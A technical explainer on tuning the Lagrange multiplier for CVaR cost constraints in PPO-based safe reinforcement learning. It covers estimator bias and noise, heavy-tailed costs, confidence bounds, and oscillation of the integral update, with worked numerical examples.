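# Updating the Lagrange multiplier under a CVaR constraint: noise, bias and instability in PPO-style safe reinforcement learning

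## CVaR constraints and the Lagrange multiplier in PPO training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards actions that earned more reward. Constrained or "safe" reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or danger. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, a robot earns reward for reaching goals or pressing buttons, and by default incurs a cost of 1 at every time step in which it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone. The agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping some summary of the cost at or below a limit.

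That summary is usually the average over episodes, where an episode is one complete run of the task. The average hides rare episodes with very high cost. A policy whose cost is 0 in 95 out of 100 episodes and 500 in the other five has an average cost of 25, the same as a policy whose cost is 25 in every episode. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. Over the worst 5%, it is 500 for the first policy and 25 for the second.

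### The constrained problem and the price of violation

Write C for the episode cost, the total cost of one episode under the current policy, and J(θ) for the mean total reward of a policy with parameters θ. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(C) \le d,$$

where d is the cost limit and ρ is the chosen summary of cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the work that introduced Safety Gym, took ρ to be the mean and set d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps. They listed CVaR as another summary that the same framework can hold.

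The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective by charging for cost above the limit:

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = J(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(\rho(C) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Training seeks a policy that maximizes L and a multiplier λ that minimizes it. While the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and increasing λ always lowers L. Once the policy is under the limit, λ = 0 minimizes L. The policy and λ can settle only where the constraint holds and either λ is zero or the cost equals d. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". This economic interpretation is exact at a smooth solution, where λ equals the extra reward gained by permitting one more unit of cost.

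Nobody knows that price in advance. A penalty that is too small leaves the agent unsafe, and one that is too large can stop it from learning anything, as Ray and colleagues point out. The right value also depends on arbitrary units: multiply every reward by ten and the right λ grows tenfold. So the training loop learns λ from data, by a gradient step on L:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(\hat\rho_k - d)\big).$$

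Here ρ̂ₖ is the estimate of ρ(C) from the k-th batch of episodes, K_I is the step size, and ρ̂ₖ − d is the constraint signal. With d = 25 and K_I = 0.01, a batch with ρ̂ₖ = 35 raises λ by 0.1, and one with ρ̂ₖ = 20 lowers it by 0.05. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified this rule as integral control, in which a controller responds to the running sum of past errors. The rule is called the integral update because λ is such a sum, except when the floor at zero applies.

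### The PPO-Lagrangian loop

The policy half of the problem needs its own algorithm, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common choice. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take many gradient steps on one batch of experience, which with the ordinary policy gradient often changes the policy destructively. For each action in the batch, PPO computes the ratio r of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data. It also computes an advantage A, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. It then maximises the batch average of

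$$\min\big(r A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,A\big), \qquad \kappa \approx 0.2.$$

(The paper writes ε for κ, but ε has another meaning below.) With κ = 0.2, the objective stops rising once r passes 1.2 for a good action or drops below 0.8 for a bad one, so moving r further on the same data gains nothing. If an update makes a good action less likely or a bad one more likely, the minimum keeps the full loss. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version with κ = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

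PPO-Lagrangian puts the two halves together. One iteration runs as follows.

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch. Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps for their simpler robots, which makes 30 episodes, and 60,000 steps for a four-legged one.
2. Add up the cost within each episode and average over the N episodes of the batch, which gives ρ̂ₖ.
3. Apply the integral update to λ.
4. Estimate a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c for every action, combine them into (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ), and run PPO's clipped update on the result.

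Dividing by 1 + λ in the last step controls the step size. Stooke and colleagues observed that a large λ can otherwise make parameter changes too large and destabilise learning. The division scales the whole objective by a positive number, so it does not change which policy is best for a given λ. After the division, reward has weight 1/(1 + λ) and cost has weight λ/(1 + λ), which sum to one. The weights are equal at λ = 1. At λ = 9, reward has weight 0.1 and cost 0.9, compared with 1 and 9 in the undivided objective.

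Implementations differ in small ways that affect the tuning of λ. In the code of OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, the λ update comes before the policy update, as above. The library's guide, *Lagrangian Methods*, places it afterwards, so in an implementation that followed the guide, the policy would respond to each batch's signal one iteration later. Some versions also pass the gradient for λ through Adam, an optimiser that rescales steps by the recent size of the gradients, so the change in λ no longer equals K_I times the signal. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes one such version, which still uses mean episode cost to update λ.

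When the constraint is on mean cost, basic PPO-Lagrangian reduces violations as intended, but it also loses most of the reward. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks, it finished with an average of 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's constraint violation and 24% of its reward. These results used three random seeds per task and hand-tuned settings. Automatic multiplier updates are standard practice, but *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) still described the evidence on their robustness as limited.

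### VaR, CVaR and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Suppose a batch of ten episodes has these costs, in order of size:

0, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 60, 95.

The mean cost is 25, which equals the Safety Gym limit, so the signal for a mean constraint is zero. A tail fraction of ε = 0.2 covers the worst fifth of episodes. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest cost such that at least a share 1 − ε of episodes cost that much or less. Eight of the ten episodes cost 25 or less, so VaR is 25. CVaR is the mean of the worst two, (60 + 95)/2 = 77.5. If the worst episode had cost 950 instead of 95, CVaR would rise to 505 and VaR would still be 25.

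*Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* explains that CVaR is, in general, a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. With ε = 0.25, the tail of the ten-episode batch holds two and a half episodes, so the episode with cost 25 gets half weight and CVaR is (95 + 60 + 12.5)/2.5 = 67. A common shorthand defines CVaR as the mean of all costs at or above VaR. This is correct for continuous costs, but in a finite batch it can give too much weight to the episode at VaR. Here it would average 25, 60 and 95 and give 60.

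Sorting and averaging is easy for a fixed batch but awkward inside gradient-based training, because the boundary of the tail moves whenever the policy does. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), working on investment portfolios, found a way round this. Write (x)⁺ for x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_{\eta}\; \Big\{\, \eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big] \Big\}.$$

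The auxiliary variable η is a threshold. For the ten episodes and ε = 0.2, the expression in braces takes these values:

| Threshold η | 0 | 20 | 25 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 125 | 80 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 87.5 |

Raising η by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts the share of episodes above η, divided by ε, from the second. These changes cancel when that share equals ε, the condition that defines VaR. In this small batch, every η from 25 to 60 leaves exactly two episodes above it, so every value in that range minimizes the sum. For a continuous distribution with no gaps, only one value does.

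For any fixed η, the expression is an ordinary expectation, which a batch average can estimate. Any η that does not minimise it gives a value above the CVaR. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses this bound to show that a policy satisfies the CVaR constraint exactly when some η brings the expression to d or below, so η and the policy can be optimised together. At the minimum, a small change in η has no first-order effect on the value, so the policy gradient can treat η as a constant. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) justifies this step by the envelope theorem.

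### The loop with a CVaR constraint

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) combined this formula with PPO and named the result CVaR-Proximal-Policy-Optimization, or CPPO. Stooke and colleagues had already used "CPPO" for constraint-controlled PPO, which limits the mean cost and does not use CVaR. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists that method as CPPOPID. From here on, CPPO means the CVaR algorithm.

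CPPO constrains the return D, the discounted total reward of an episode, instead of a separate safety cost. It requires the mean return of the worst episodes to be at least β. Low return corresponds to high cost, and four substitutions convert between the return and cost notations.

| Quantity | In returns, as in Ying and colleagues | In costs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of an episode | D | C = −D |
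| Size of the tail | confidence level α | ε = 1 − α |
| Limit | return at least β | cost at most d = −β |
| Threshold | η | −η |

Ray and colleagues had earlier objected to safety methods that put a risk measure on the reward alone, because these mix up task performance with safety. The objection does not affect the update equations, which keep their form when C is a separate safety cost. The algorithm of Chow and colleagues confirms this. It minimises one cost and constrains another, and its updates for η and λ match CPPO's once translated into CPPO's terms, apart from shrinking step sizes and bounds on the variables.

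After each batch of N episodes, with costs C₁ to C_N, CPPO updates its threshold, policy and multiplier. In costs, the threshold update is

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - K_\eta\,\lambda\,\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{C_i \ge \eta\}\Big).$$

The sum counts the episodes at or above the threshold η. The threshold rises if these episodes make up more than a share ε of the batch and falls if they make up less. The step is proportional to λ, so η does not move when λ is zero.

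The policy update adds a tail penalty to PPO's usual gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + K_\theta\,\Big[\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (C_i-\eta)^+\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau_i)\Big].$$

L_PPO is the clipped objective for reward, and P_θ(τᵢ) is the probability of the whole i-th episode under the policy. The second term makes the actions of a bad episode less likely, in proportion to how far its cost exceeded η. Episodes below the threshold contribute nothing to it. (The paper's pseudocode prints the PPO term with the opposite sign, which contradicts the gradient derived in its main text and is almost certainly a misprint.)

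Last comes the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda + K_I\,\Big[\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i-\eta)^+ - d\Big]\Big).$$

The pseudocode does not stop λ from going below zero, though the problem it solves requires λ ≥ 0. CPPO also changes the limit d during training.

For the same ten episodes, with ε = 0.2, a CVaR limit of 60, λ = 1 and K_I = 0.01, the update to λ depends on η. If η is 40, two episodes exceed it, so the threshold does not change, and the signal is 77.5 − 60 = 17.5, which raises λ by 0.175. If η lags at 20, the CVaR estimate is 80 instead of 77.5, and λ rises by 0.2.

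CPPO's policy step has fewer safeguards than PPO-Lagrangian's. It does not divide by 1 + λ, and it clips only the reward term. With ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε multiplies the excess cost of each tail episode by ten. The penalty also applies equally to every action in an episode, whereas a cost advantage would identify the actions that caused the cost. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) calls the direct policy update fragile in practice and replaces it with a clipped penalty based on advantage estimates, but leaves the gradients for η and λ unchanged. Ying and colleagues' main experiments compare returns on five simulated locomotion tasks, with and without disturbances. They do not show how λ behaved or how close the CVaR came to its limit, so CPPO's good scores are weak evidence about the multiplier rule.

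Later work keeps the update rule but changes the data used in it. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), PPO first improves the policy with λ and the threshold fixed, and new episodes from the updated policy are then used to update both. This requires extra simulation, but it means that λ is updated with data from the policy it will act on next. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), which uses a policy algorithm other than PPO, drops the threshold from the multiplier update and computes CVaR directly from a sliding window of recent episode costs. It uses observed costs to keep errors in the learned value estimates out of λ.

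### What changes for λ

The multiplier update for CVaR has the same form as the integral update in PPO-Lagrangian. It adds K_I times the signal to λ and clips the result at zero. However, the signal is now an estimate of the tail rather than a batch mean to which all N episodes contribute equally. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* puts the effective sample size at εN, which is three for a Safety Gym batch of 30 episodes with ε = 0.1. With the threshold η held fixed, one more unit of cost in a tail episode moves the signal by 1/(εN), ten times its effect on the mean, while one more unit in an episode well below η has no effect. In CPPO, the signal also depends on η, which training must learn with a step size that grows and shrinks with λ.

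## Noise and bias in the CVaR estimate

Each multiplier update needs the CVaR of the current policy, which the training code must estimate from the costs of the episodes it has run. The bias of this estimate is its average error over many batches collected with the same policy, and the signal noise s is its standard deviation across those batches. The mean cost of a batch of complete episodes is unbiased, but a CVaR estimate usually has some bias, and the sign of the bias depends on how the code sets the threshold η.

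### How the code obtains the estimate

The most direct method sorts the batch and averages the worst εN costs. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) gives the classical formula, which rounds εN down to a whole number k, adds the k largest costs, and divides the sum by εN. The rounding matters in small batches. With N = 30 and ε = 0.05, εN is 1.5, so k is 1. If the two worst costs are 90 and 84, the formula returns 90/1.5 = 60. The exact CVaR of the batch also counts half of the second-worst cost, which gives (90 + 42)/1.5 = 88.

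CPPO and the algorithm of Chow and colleagues instead evaluate the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression at their learned η. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2014) adds a running estimate ψ. After an episode with cost C, the algorithm moves ψ a small step towards η + (C − η)⁺/ε and updates λ from ψ. The estimate therefore mixes costs from the current policy with costs from recent earlier policies.

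A distributional cost critic is a neural network that predicts the whole distribution of future cost, often as a list of quantiles. The CVaR is then the mean of the highest predicted quantiles. CVaR-CPO uses such a critic, but it has no learned multiplier and keeps each policy update within a fixed distance of the old policy. The critic can draw on many earlier episodes, so its output may vary less than a batch average, but any error in its predictions directly affects the constraint.

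### The sign of the bias

Write Ĥ(η) for the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression computed on a batch, as in CPPO's multiplier update, and H(η) for its expectation. The true CVaR is the minimum of H, which lies at η = VaR. Suppose the code picks the η that minimises Ĥ on the same batch. In every batch, that minimum is at most the value of Ĥ at the true VaR. The same ordering holds on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\eta \hat H(\eta)\Big] \;\le\; \min_\eta \mathbb{E}\big[\hat H(\eta)\big] \;=\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C).$$

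So fitting the threshold to the batch underestimates CVaR on average. Sorting the costs and averaging the worst εN has the same bias, because this average equals the minimum of Ĥ when εN is a whole number.

A threshold η from earlier batches has the opposite effect. Because η doesn't depend on the current batch, the estimate has expectation H(η), which is never below the CVaR. For example, if costs are exponentially distributed with mean 10 and ε = 0.1, VaR is 23.0, CVaR is 33.0, and H(η) = η + 100e^(−η/10). If the mean cost has just fallen from 20 to 10 and η is still at the old VaR of 46.1, the expected estimate is 47.1, which is 14.0 too high. If the mean cost has risen from 5 to 10 and η is still at 11.5, the expected estimate is 43.1, which is 10.1 too high. Small lags add little bias because H is flat near its minimum, so an η that is off by 2 in either direction raises the expected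 estimate by only about 0.2.

The order of the updates decides which effect an implementation gets. Chow and colleagues update λ with the value of η from before the current batch, so their signal can only be too high on average. In the pseudocode of Ying and colleagues, η first takes one gradient step on the batch, and the same batch then updates λ. That step fits η slightly to the batch. When η starts at the true VaR, a short step lowers the expected estimate by about

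$$K_\eta\,\lambda\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon N},$$

which is 0.18 for ε = 0.1, N = 50 and K_ηλ = 1. CPPO's estimate is therefore slightly low when the policy is steady and too high when the policy changes faster than η can follow.

A cost critic can err in either direction, because it can lag behind the policy or misjudge costs it has seldom seen. Assuming a shape for the cost distribution can also make the error one-sided. Some methods fit a Gaussian to the mean and standard deviation of cost. For the exponential costs above, a Gaussian with the exact mean and standard deviation gives a CVaR of 27.5 instead of 33.0 at ε = 0.1, and 34.2 instead of 49.1 at ε = 0.02. More data would not close these gaps. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess found that, for trained policies on two simulated robot tasks, Gaussian tails with the right mean and variance underestimated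 the probability of exceeding the cost limit by factors of about two million and thirty thousand.

Unfinished episodes cause bias too. A batch with a fixed number of steps often ends mid-episode, so the recorded cost omits whatever would have followed. Counting such an episode as complete biases the estimate downwards. Dropping it over-represents short episodes, which raises the estimate if dangerous behaviour ends an episode early and lowers it if cost builds up over long ones. An implementation can instead add a critic's prediction of the missing cost, but this also adds the critic's error to the estimate.

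### Fifty episodes with exponential costs

If costs are exponentially distributed, we can also calculate the bias and noise of the sorting method exactly, for example for a batch of N = 50 complete episodes with mean cost 10.

| Estimate | True value | Bias | Standard deviation | Share of batches below the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean | 10.0 | 0 | 1.4 | 52% |
| Average of worst 5 (ε = 0.1) | 33.0 | −0.9 | 6.0 | 59% |
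| Batch maximum (ε = 0.02) | 49.1 | −4.1 | 12.7 | 69% |

The calculation uses a special property of the exponential distribution: the excess over any threshold is again exponential with mean 10. The average of the worst k costs therefore behaves like the (k + 1)-th largest cost plus the average of k fresh exponential draws. Its mean and variance are

$$10\Big(\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\frac1i + 1\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 100\Big(\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\frac1{i^2}+\frac1k\Big).$$

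For k = 5, the first sum is 2.216 and the second is 0.162, so the mean is 32.2, compared with a true CVaR of 33.0, and the standard deviation is √36.2 = 6.0. For k = 1, the mean is 45.0 and the standard deviation is √162.5 = 12.7.

At ε = 0.1, the bias is about a seventh of the noise in a single batch. If the limit is d = 30, the policy violates the constraint by 3.0. About 39% of batches would still give an estimate below 30 and lower λ when it should rise, mostly because of noise. At ε = 0.02, the bias grows to a third of the noise.

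Larger batches reduce bias faster than noise. With ε = 0.1, going from 50 to 100 episodes shrinks the bias from −0.9 to −0.4, while the standard deviation falls only to 4.3. Averaging the estimates from two separate batches of 50 would also bring the standard deviation to about 4.3, but the bias would stay at −0.9. Pooling the episodes and sorting them together is better, provided the policy has barely changed between the batches.

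CPPO's moving limit adds further noise. Ying and colleagues set the limit to the mean outcome of the worst K episodes of the previous batch, with K/N larger than ε. With K = 10 in the example and the sorting estimate for the CVaR, the limit has a standard deviation of 4.2, and the noise in the signal rises from 6.0 to 7.3. The signal is also positive on average when the policy does not change, because the mean over the worst 10% of episodes exceeds the mean over the worst 20%.

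### How noise grows as the tail shrinks

Tangri and Calliess derive a general formula for the noise. They divide the variance of the estimated signal by the square of the true signal, a ratio called relative variance. Let m be the mean excess of tail costs over VaR, which equals CVaR − VaR. Let R be the mean squared excess of tail costs divided by m². With η fixed at the true VaR, the relative variance is

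$$\frac{s^2}{(\mathrm{CVaR}-d)^2}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad s^2 = m^2\Big(\frac{R}{\varepsilon N}-\frac1N\Big).$$

For the exponential costs, m = 10 and R = 2 at every ε. The formula gives s = 6.2 at ε = 0.1 and s = 14.1 at ε = 0.02. These values are slightly above those in the table, where the threshold came from sorting the same batch. The difference is small because the error in a fitted threshold has a second-order effect on the estimate. Prashanth and colleagues reach the same conclusion by splitting the estimation error into the error at the true VaR and a term containing the product of two small errors, one in the threshold and one in the share of episodes beyond it. The approximation is worst when the tail holds only one or two episodes.

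From the formula, Tangri and Calliess conclude that relative variance grows in proportion to 1/(εN). Moving from the worst 10% to the worst 2% then takes five times as many episodes for the same relative precision. The result rests on several assumptions:

- All N episodes are independent and come from one fixed policy, and no critic contributes to the estimate.
- VaR and the cost limit are positive, and no share of episodes has a cost exactly equal to VaR. Costs that count unsafe steps are whole numbers, so they can break the second condition.
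- R stays bounded as ε shrinks, which rules out the heaviest tails.
- The gap between CVaR and the limit stays in proportion to m.

The last assumption fails as a Lagrangian method converges to a solution where the constraint is active. Training moves CVaR towards d, and the relative variance grows without limit because its denominator goes to zero. In the exponential example with ε = 0.1, the relative variance is 0.4 for d = 23, 4.1 for d = 30 and 36 for d = 32, while the noise s stays at 6.2. Tangri and Calliess call this divergence an artefact of the metric, since it would happen with any estimator. For a multiplier update, s is more useful than the relative variance because K_I multiplies the absolute error in the signal.

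The scaling can also fail for costs with a hard upper bound. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst fraction ε lies between 1 − ε and 1. A smaller ε narrows this range, so the few tail episodes differ less from one another. At a fixed distance from the constraint limit, the relative variance of the multiplier's signal then falls as ε shrinks. However, the relative variance of the constraint's policy gradient is at least (1 − ε)/(εN) for every policy, so the policy update becomes noisier even when the multiplier's signal does not.

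Tangri and Calliess checked the scaling on IcyLake, a 4 × 4 grid where the agent must reach a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. Over 30 random seeds, the relative variance of the CVaR constraint and of its gradient grew as ε approached zero. The relative variance stayed flat for an alternative constraint built from the mean and variance of all episode costs. The theory leaves out learned critics, but the gradient estimates used them, so the pattern does not depend on that simplification. However, the CVaR measurements came from CVaR-CPO, not a Lagrangian method, and a single small grid is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact rate.

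### Skewed errors

The errors are also skewed. Most batches contain too few extreme episodes and underestimate the CVaR, while a few contain too many and overestimate it by a lot. In the exponential example with ε = 0.02, the true CVaR is 49.1, but the median estimate is 42.9. One batch in twenty gives an estimate below 28.4, which is 14.5 below the median, and one in twenty gives an estimate above 68.8, which is 25.9 above it.

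A CVaR estimate can be heavily skewed and still have almost no bias. Suppose that 1% of episodes have a cost of 500 and the rest have a cost of 0. With ε = 0.1, the true CVaR is 50. In a batch of 50 episodes, the average of the worst five is 100 times the number of costly episodes, so it is never 50. About 61% of batches contain no costly episode and give 0, 31% give 100, and the remaining 9% give more. The estimate has practically no bias because these values average out to almost exactly 50, but most multiplier updates would use an estimate of 0, as if the policy were perfectly safe.

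In this example, the share f of episodes with a positive cost is smaller than ε, so VaR is zero. Tangri and Calliess show that the number of informative episodes is then fN. Here fN is half an episode per batch, although εN is five. As a policy becomes safer, the tail can therefore end up with no informative episodes, even though ε and N stay the same.

Error bars computed from the same batch are a poor guide to the error in the CVaR estimate. With right-skewed costs, a batch that misses the extreme episodes has both a low tail average and a small spread among its tail costs, so the estimate looks most precise when it is too low. When the tail consists of one episode, there is no spread to measure.

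### Heavy tails

VaR depends on how many episodes exceed a cost, while CVaR also depends on how far they exceed it. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) can therefore bound the error of estimated VaR without restricting the tail, but needs a restriction for CVaR. For light-tailed costs, whose extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast, Prashanth and colleagues prove that the probability of an error larger than x is at most a constant times exp(−cNε²x²) for moderate x, where c depends on the cost distribution.

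This bound shows that large errors become exponentially unlikely as N grows, but it is a poor guide to batch size. At a fixed confidence level, the error bound scales as 1/(ε√N), whereas the variance formula gives an error that scales as 1/√(εN) when m and R stay constant. At ε = 0.02, the two differ by a factor of about seven, ignoring constants.

Heavier tails can make the variance of the CVaR estimate infinite. Suppose the probability of a cost above x is (5/x)² for x ≥ 5, which is a Pareto distribution. Its mean is 10, as in the exponential example, but its variance is infinite. At ε = 0.02, the true CVaR is 70.7. The maximum of 50 episodes has a mean of 62.8 and a median of 42.6. It is below the true CVaR in 78% of batches and above 156 in 5% of them. The median is almost the same as with exponential costs, so a typical batch gives similar estimates for two policies whose true CVaRs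 are 49.1 and 70.7.

Safety Gym's default costs have finite variance, because an episode of 1,000 steps costs at most 1,000. But this cap does little to reduce noise in the CVaR estimate when most episodes cost about 10. Under the Pareto distribution, only one episode in 40,000 would cost more than 1,000, so the cap would almost never change a batch of 50.

One remedy for heavy-tailed costs is to discard extreme values. Prashanth and colleagues leave out any cost above a cutoff, which starts low and rises as more samples arrive. Their guarantee requires a known bound on the average of C^p for some p between 1 and 2. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes when p = 2 and eight times as many when p = 1.5. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) also uses truncation to analyse heavy-tailed losses. For a safety constraint, however, truncation removes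 the catastrophic episodes that the constraint exists to prevent, which adds downward bias to the estimate.

Extreme-value methods keep these episodes and fit a curve to the tail. Troop and Godin (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high threshold. A lower threshold provides more data but makes the model less accurate, which biases the CVaR estimate. They estimate and correct this bias, and in their experiments the corrected estimator was significantly more accurate than competing ones. The correction matters because such fits can underestimate the CVaR. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall* (2016) found that its extreme-value estimate of expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, was generally too low in simulations of the worst 1% of outcomes.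 In reinforcement learning, the cost distribution also changes with every policy update, so a fit to older episodes may not describe the current tail.

### What one batch can prove

*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives upper and lower confidence bounds on CVaR that were usually much tighter than earlier ones in its tests. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains that the construction starts from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed share of episodes below any given cost can be from the true share. The upper bound is the CVaR of the worst distribution within that margin.

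The one-sided 95% confidence margin for N episodes is √(ln 20/(2N)), or 0.173 for 50 episodes. This is larger than a tail fraction of ε = 0.1, so the worst distribution within the margin can place the entire tail at the highest possible cost. With Safety Gym's default costs, the upper bound on CVaR is then 1,000, whatever the batch contains. The bound can fall below 1,000 only with at least 150 episodes at ε = 0.1, or 3,745 at ε = 0.02.

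The lower bound is more informative. With 50 episodes and ε = 0.1, it is roughly the average of the observed costs between the 73rd and 83rd percentiles, or about 15 in the exponential example. Without assumptions about the shape of the tail, we can therefore use such a batch to prove that a policy violates a limit of 10, but we cannot use any batch of this size to prove that a policy satisfies a limit below 1,000.

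## Oscillation and overshoot under the standard update

Even if the true CVaR of every policy were known, the cost and multiplier could still oscillate around their equilibrium for many iterations because the integral update reacts late. The same happens with a constraint on mean cost. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the instability as a broadly recognised problem even for methods with a single multiplier. A noisy CVaR estimate worsens the instability because the feedback loop turns estimation errors into real changes in the policy's tail cost.

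### Why λ lags the cost

Under the integral update, λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling quickly. λ therefore peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, and the large penalty keeps pushing the cost down. λ then falls until the cost has climbed back to the limit. By that point the penalty is too small, and the cost rises above the limit again.

In a steady oscillation, λ therefore peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost. Stooke and colleagues plotted this 90-degree shift for a four-legged Safety Gym robot that had to press buttons under a cost limit of 200. With the standard update, they saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most Safety Gym environments. OmniSafe's developers ran PPO-Lagrangian on four tasks with five seeds and also reported significant oscillations, with more extreme costs than the alternatives they plotted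 beside it. Their plots leave out points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the true extremes were probably larger.

### The multiplier as a spring

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, explained the swings in the 1980s with an analogy from mechanics. They treated training as continuous in time and let the parameters and the multiplier follow their gradients together. In the notation used here, with dots for rates of change,

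$$\dot\theta = \nabla J - \lambda\nabla\rho, \qquad \dot\lambda = K_I(\rho - d).$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot\theta + A\dot\theta + K_I(\rho-d)\nabla\rho = 0, \qquad A = -\nabla^2 J + \lambda\nabla^2\rho.$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring, which pulls the policy towards the constraint with a stiffness set by the step size K_I. The matrix A is the friction, which comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost. A does not depend on K_I, so a larger step size stiffens the spring without adding friction.

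Platt and Barr then tracked the system's total energy. With K_I = 1, this energy is half the squared speed of the parameters plus half the squared violation, and it changes at the rate −θ̇ᵀAθ̇. If A is positive definite, there is friction in every direction, so the energy falls to zero and the system comes to rest on the constraint.

Damping can also be absent. In one of their test problems, recovering a codeword from a noisy analogue signal, the objective was linear and so had no curvature, and the basic method's oscillations did not die out. With a neural-network policy, A depends on the task and changes during training, so it is not guaranteed to provide damping.

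They also multiplied the constraint function by a constant k, which does not change the solution. As k grew, the state began to oscillate around the constraint. With still larger k, the oscillations became faster and convergence took longer. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* reports the same effect in a physical circuit, where stronger constraint forces made the voltages ring around the constraint.

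Multiplying the constraint by k multiplies both ρ − d and ∇ρ by k, so the stiffness grows by a factor of k². With the exponential costs of the previous section, CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 3.3 times the mean. If training only rescales the cost distribution, replacing a mean constraint with the equivalent CVaR constraint therefore multiplies the stiffness by about 11 at the same K_I. The friction stays the same, because the curvature of ρ rises by a factor of k and the equilibrium λ falls by the same factor. As a result, a step size that worked well for mean cost can cause oscillation under CVaR even without noise.

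### A linear model of the loop

Real training moves in batches, and a small discrete model gives usable numbers. Let yₖ be the true CVaR minus d in iteration k, and let λ* be the multiplier at which the policy settles exactly on the limit. Near that point, write

$$y_{k+1} = (1-h)\,y_k - b\,(\lambda_k - \lambda^*),$$

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + K_I\,(y_k + \text{bias} + \text{noise}).$$

With λ held fixed, each policy update closes a fraction h of the remaining gap between the current CVaR and the value at which it settles. One extra unit of λ lowers CVaR by b in the next iteration. If λ stays one unit above λ*, CVaR settles b/h below the limit. With h = 0.1 and b = 0.5, CVaR drops by 0.5 in the first iteration and by 5 in total.

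Spoor and colleagues ran an experiment that lets us estimate b/h for mean cost. On each of eight tasks, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds for each, and recorded the cost over the last 5% of training. The slope of final cost against λ is −b/h. Across this range of λ, the cost varied by tens of units on two of the navigation tasks and by hundreds on the tasks with a speed limit. The slope also changed along each curve, so it depends on the cost limit as well as the task. These differences remained even though the code rescaled the gradients to give reward and cost equal influence at λ = 1. Results varied widely between seeds, so any single slope is a rough estimate.

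To find out when the loop oscillates, set bias and noise to zero and eliminate λ:

$$y_{k+2} = (2-h)\,y_{k+1} - (1-h+bK_I)\,y_k.$$

Solutions have the form yₖ = zᵏ, where

$$z = \frac{2-h \pm\sqrt{h^2-4bK_I}}{2}.$$

When bK_I exceeds h²/4, the square root is imaginary and the loop oscillates. Each iteration then multiplies the amplitude of the oscillation by √(1 − h + bK_I). This factor reaches 1 at bK_I = h, and beyond that the oscillations grow until something outside the model stops them. For h = 0.1, oscillation begins at bK_I = 0.0025 and divergence at bK_I = 0.1. With b = 0.5, these correspond to step sizes K_I of 0.005 and 0.2.

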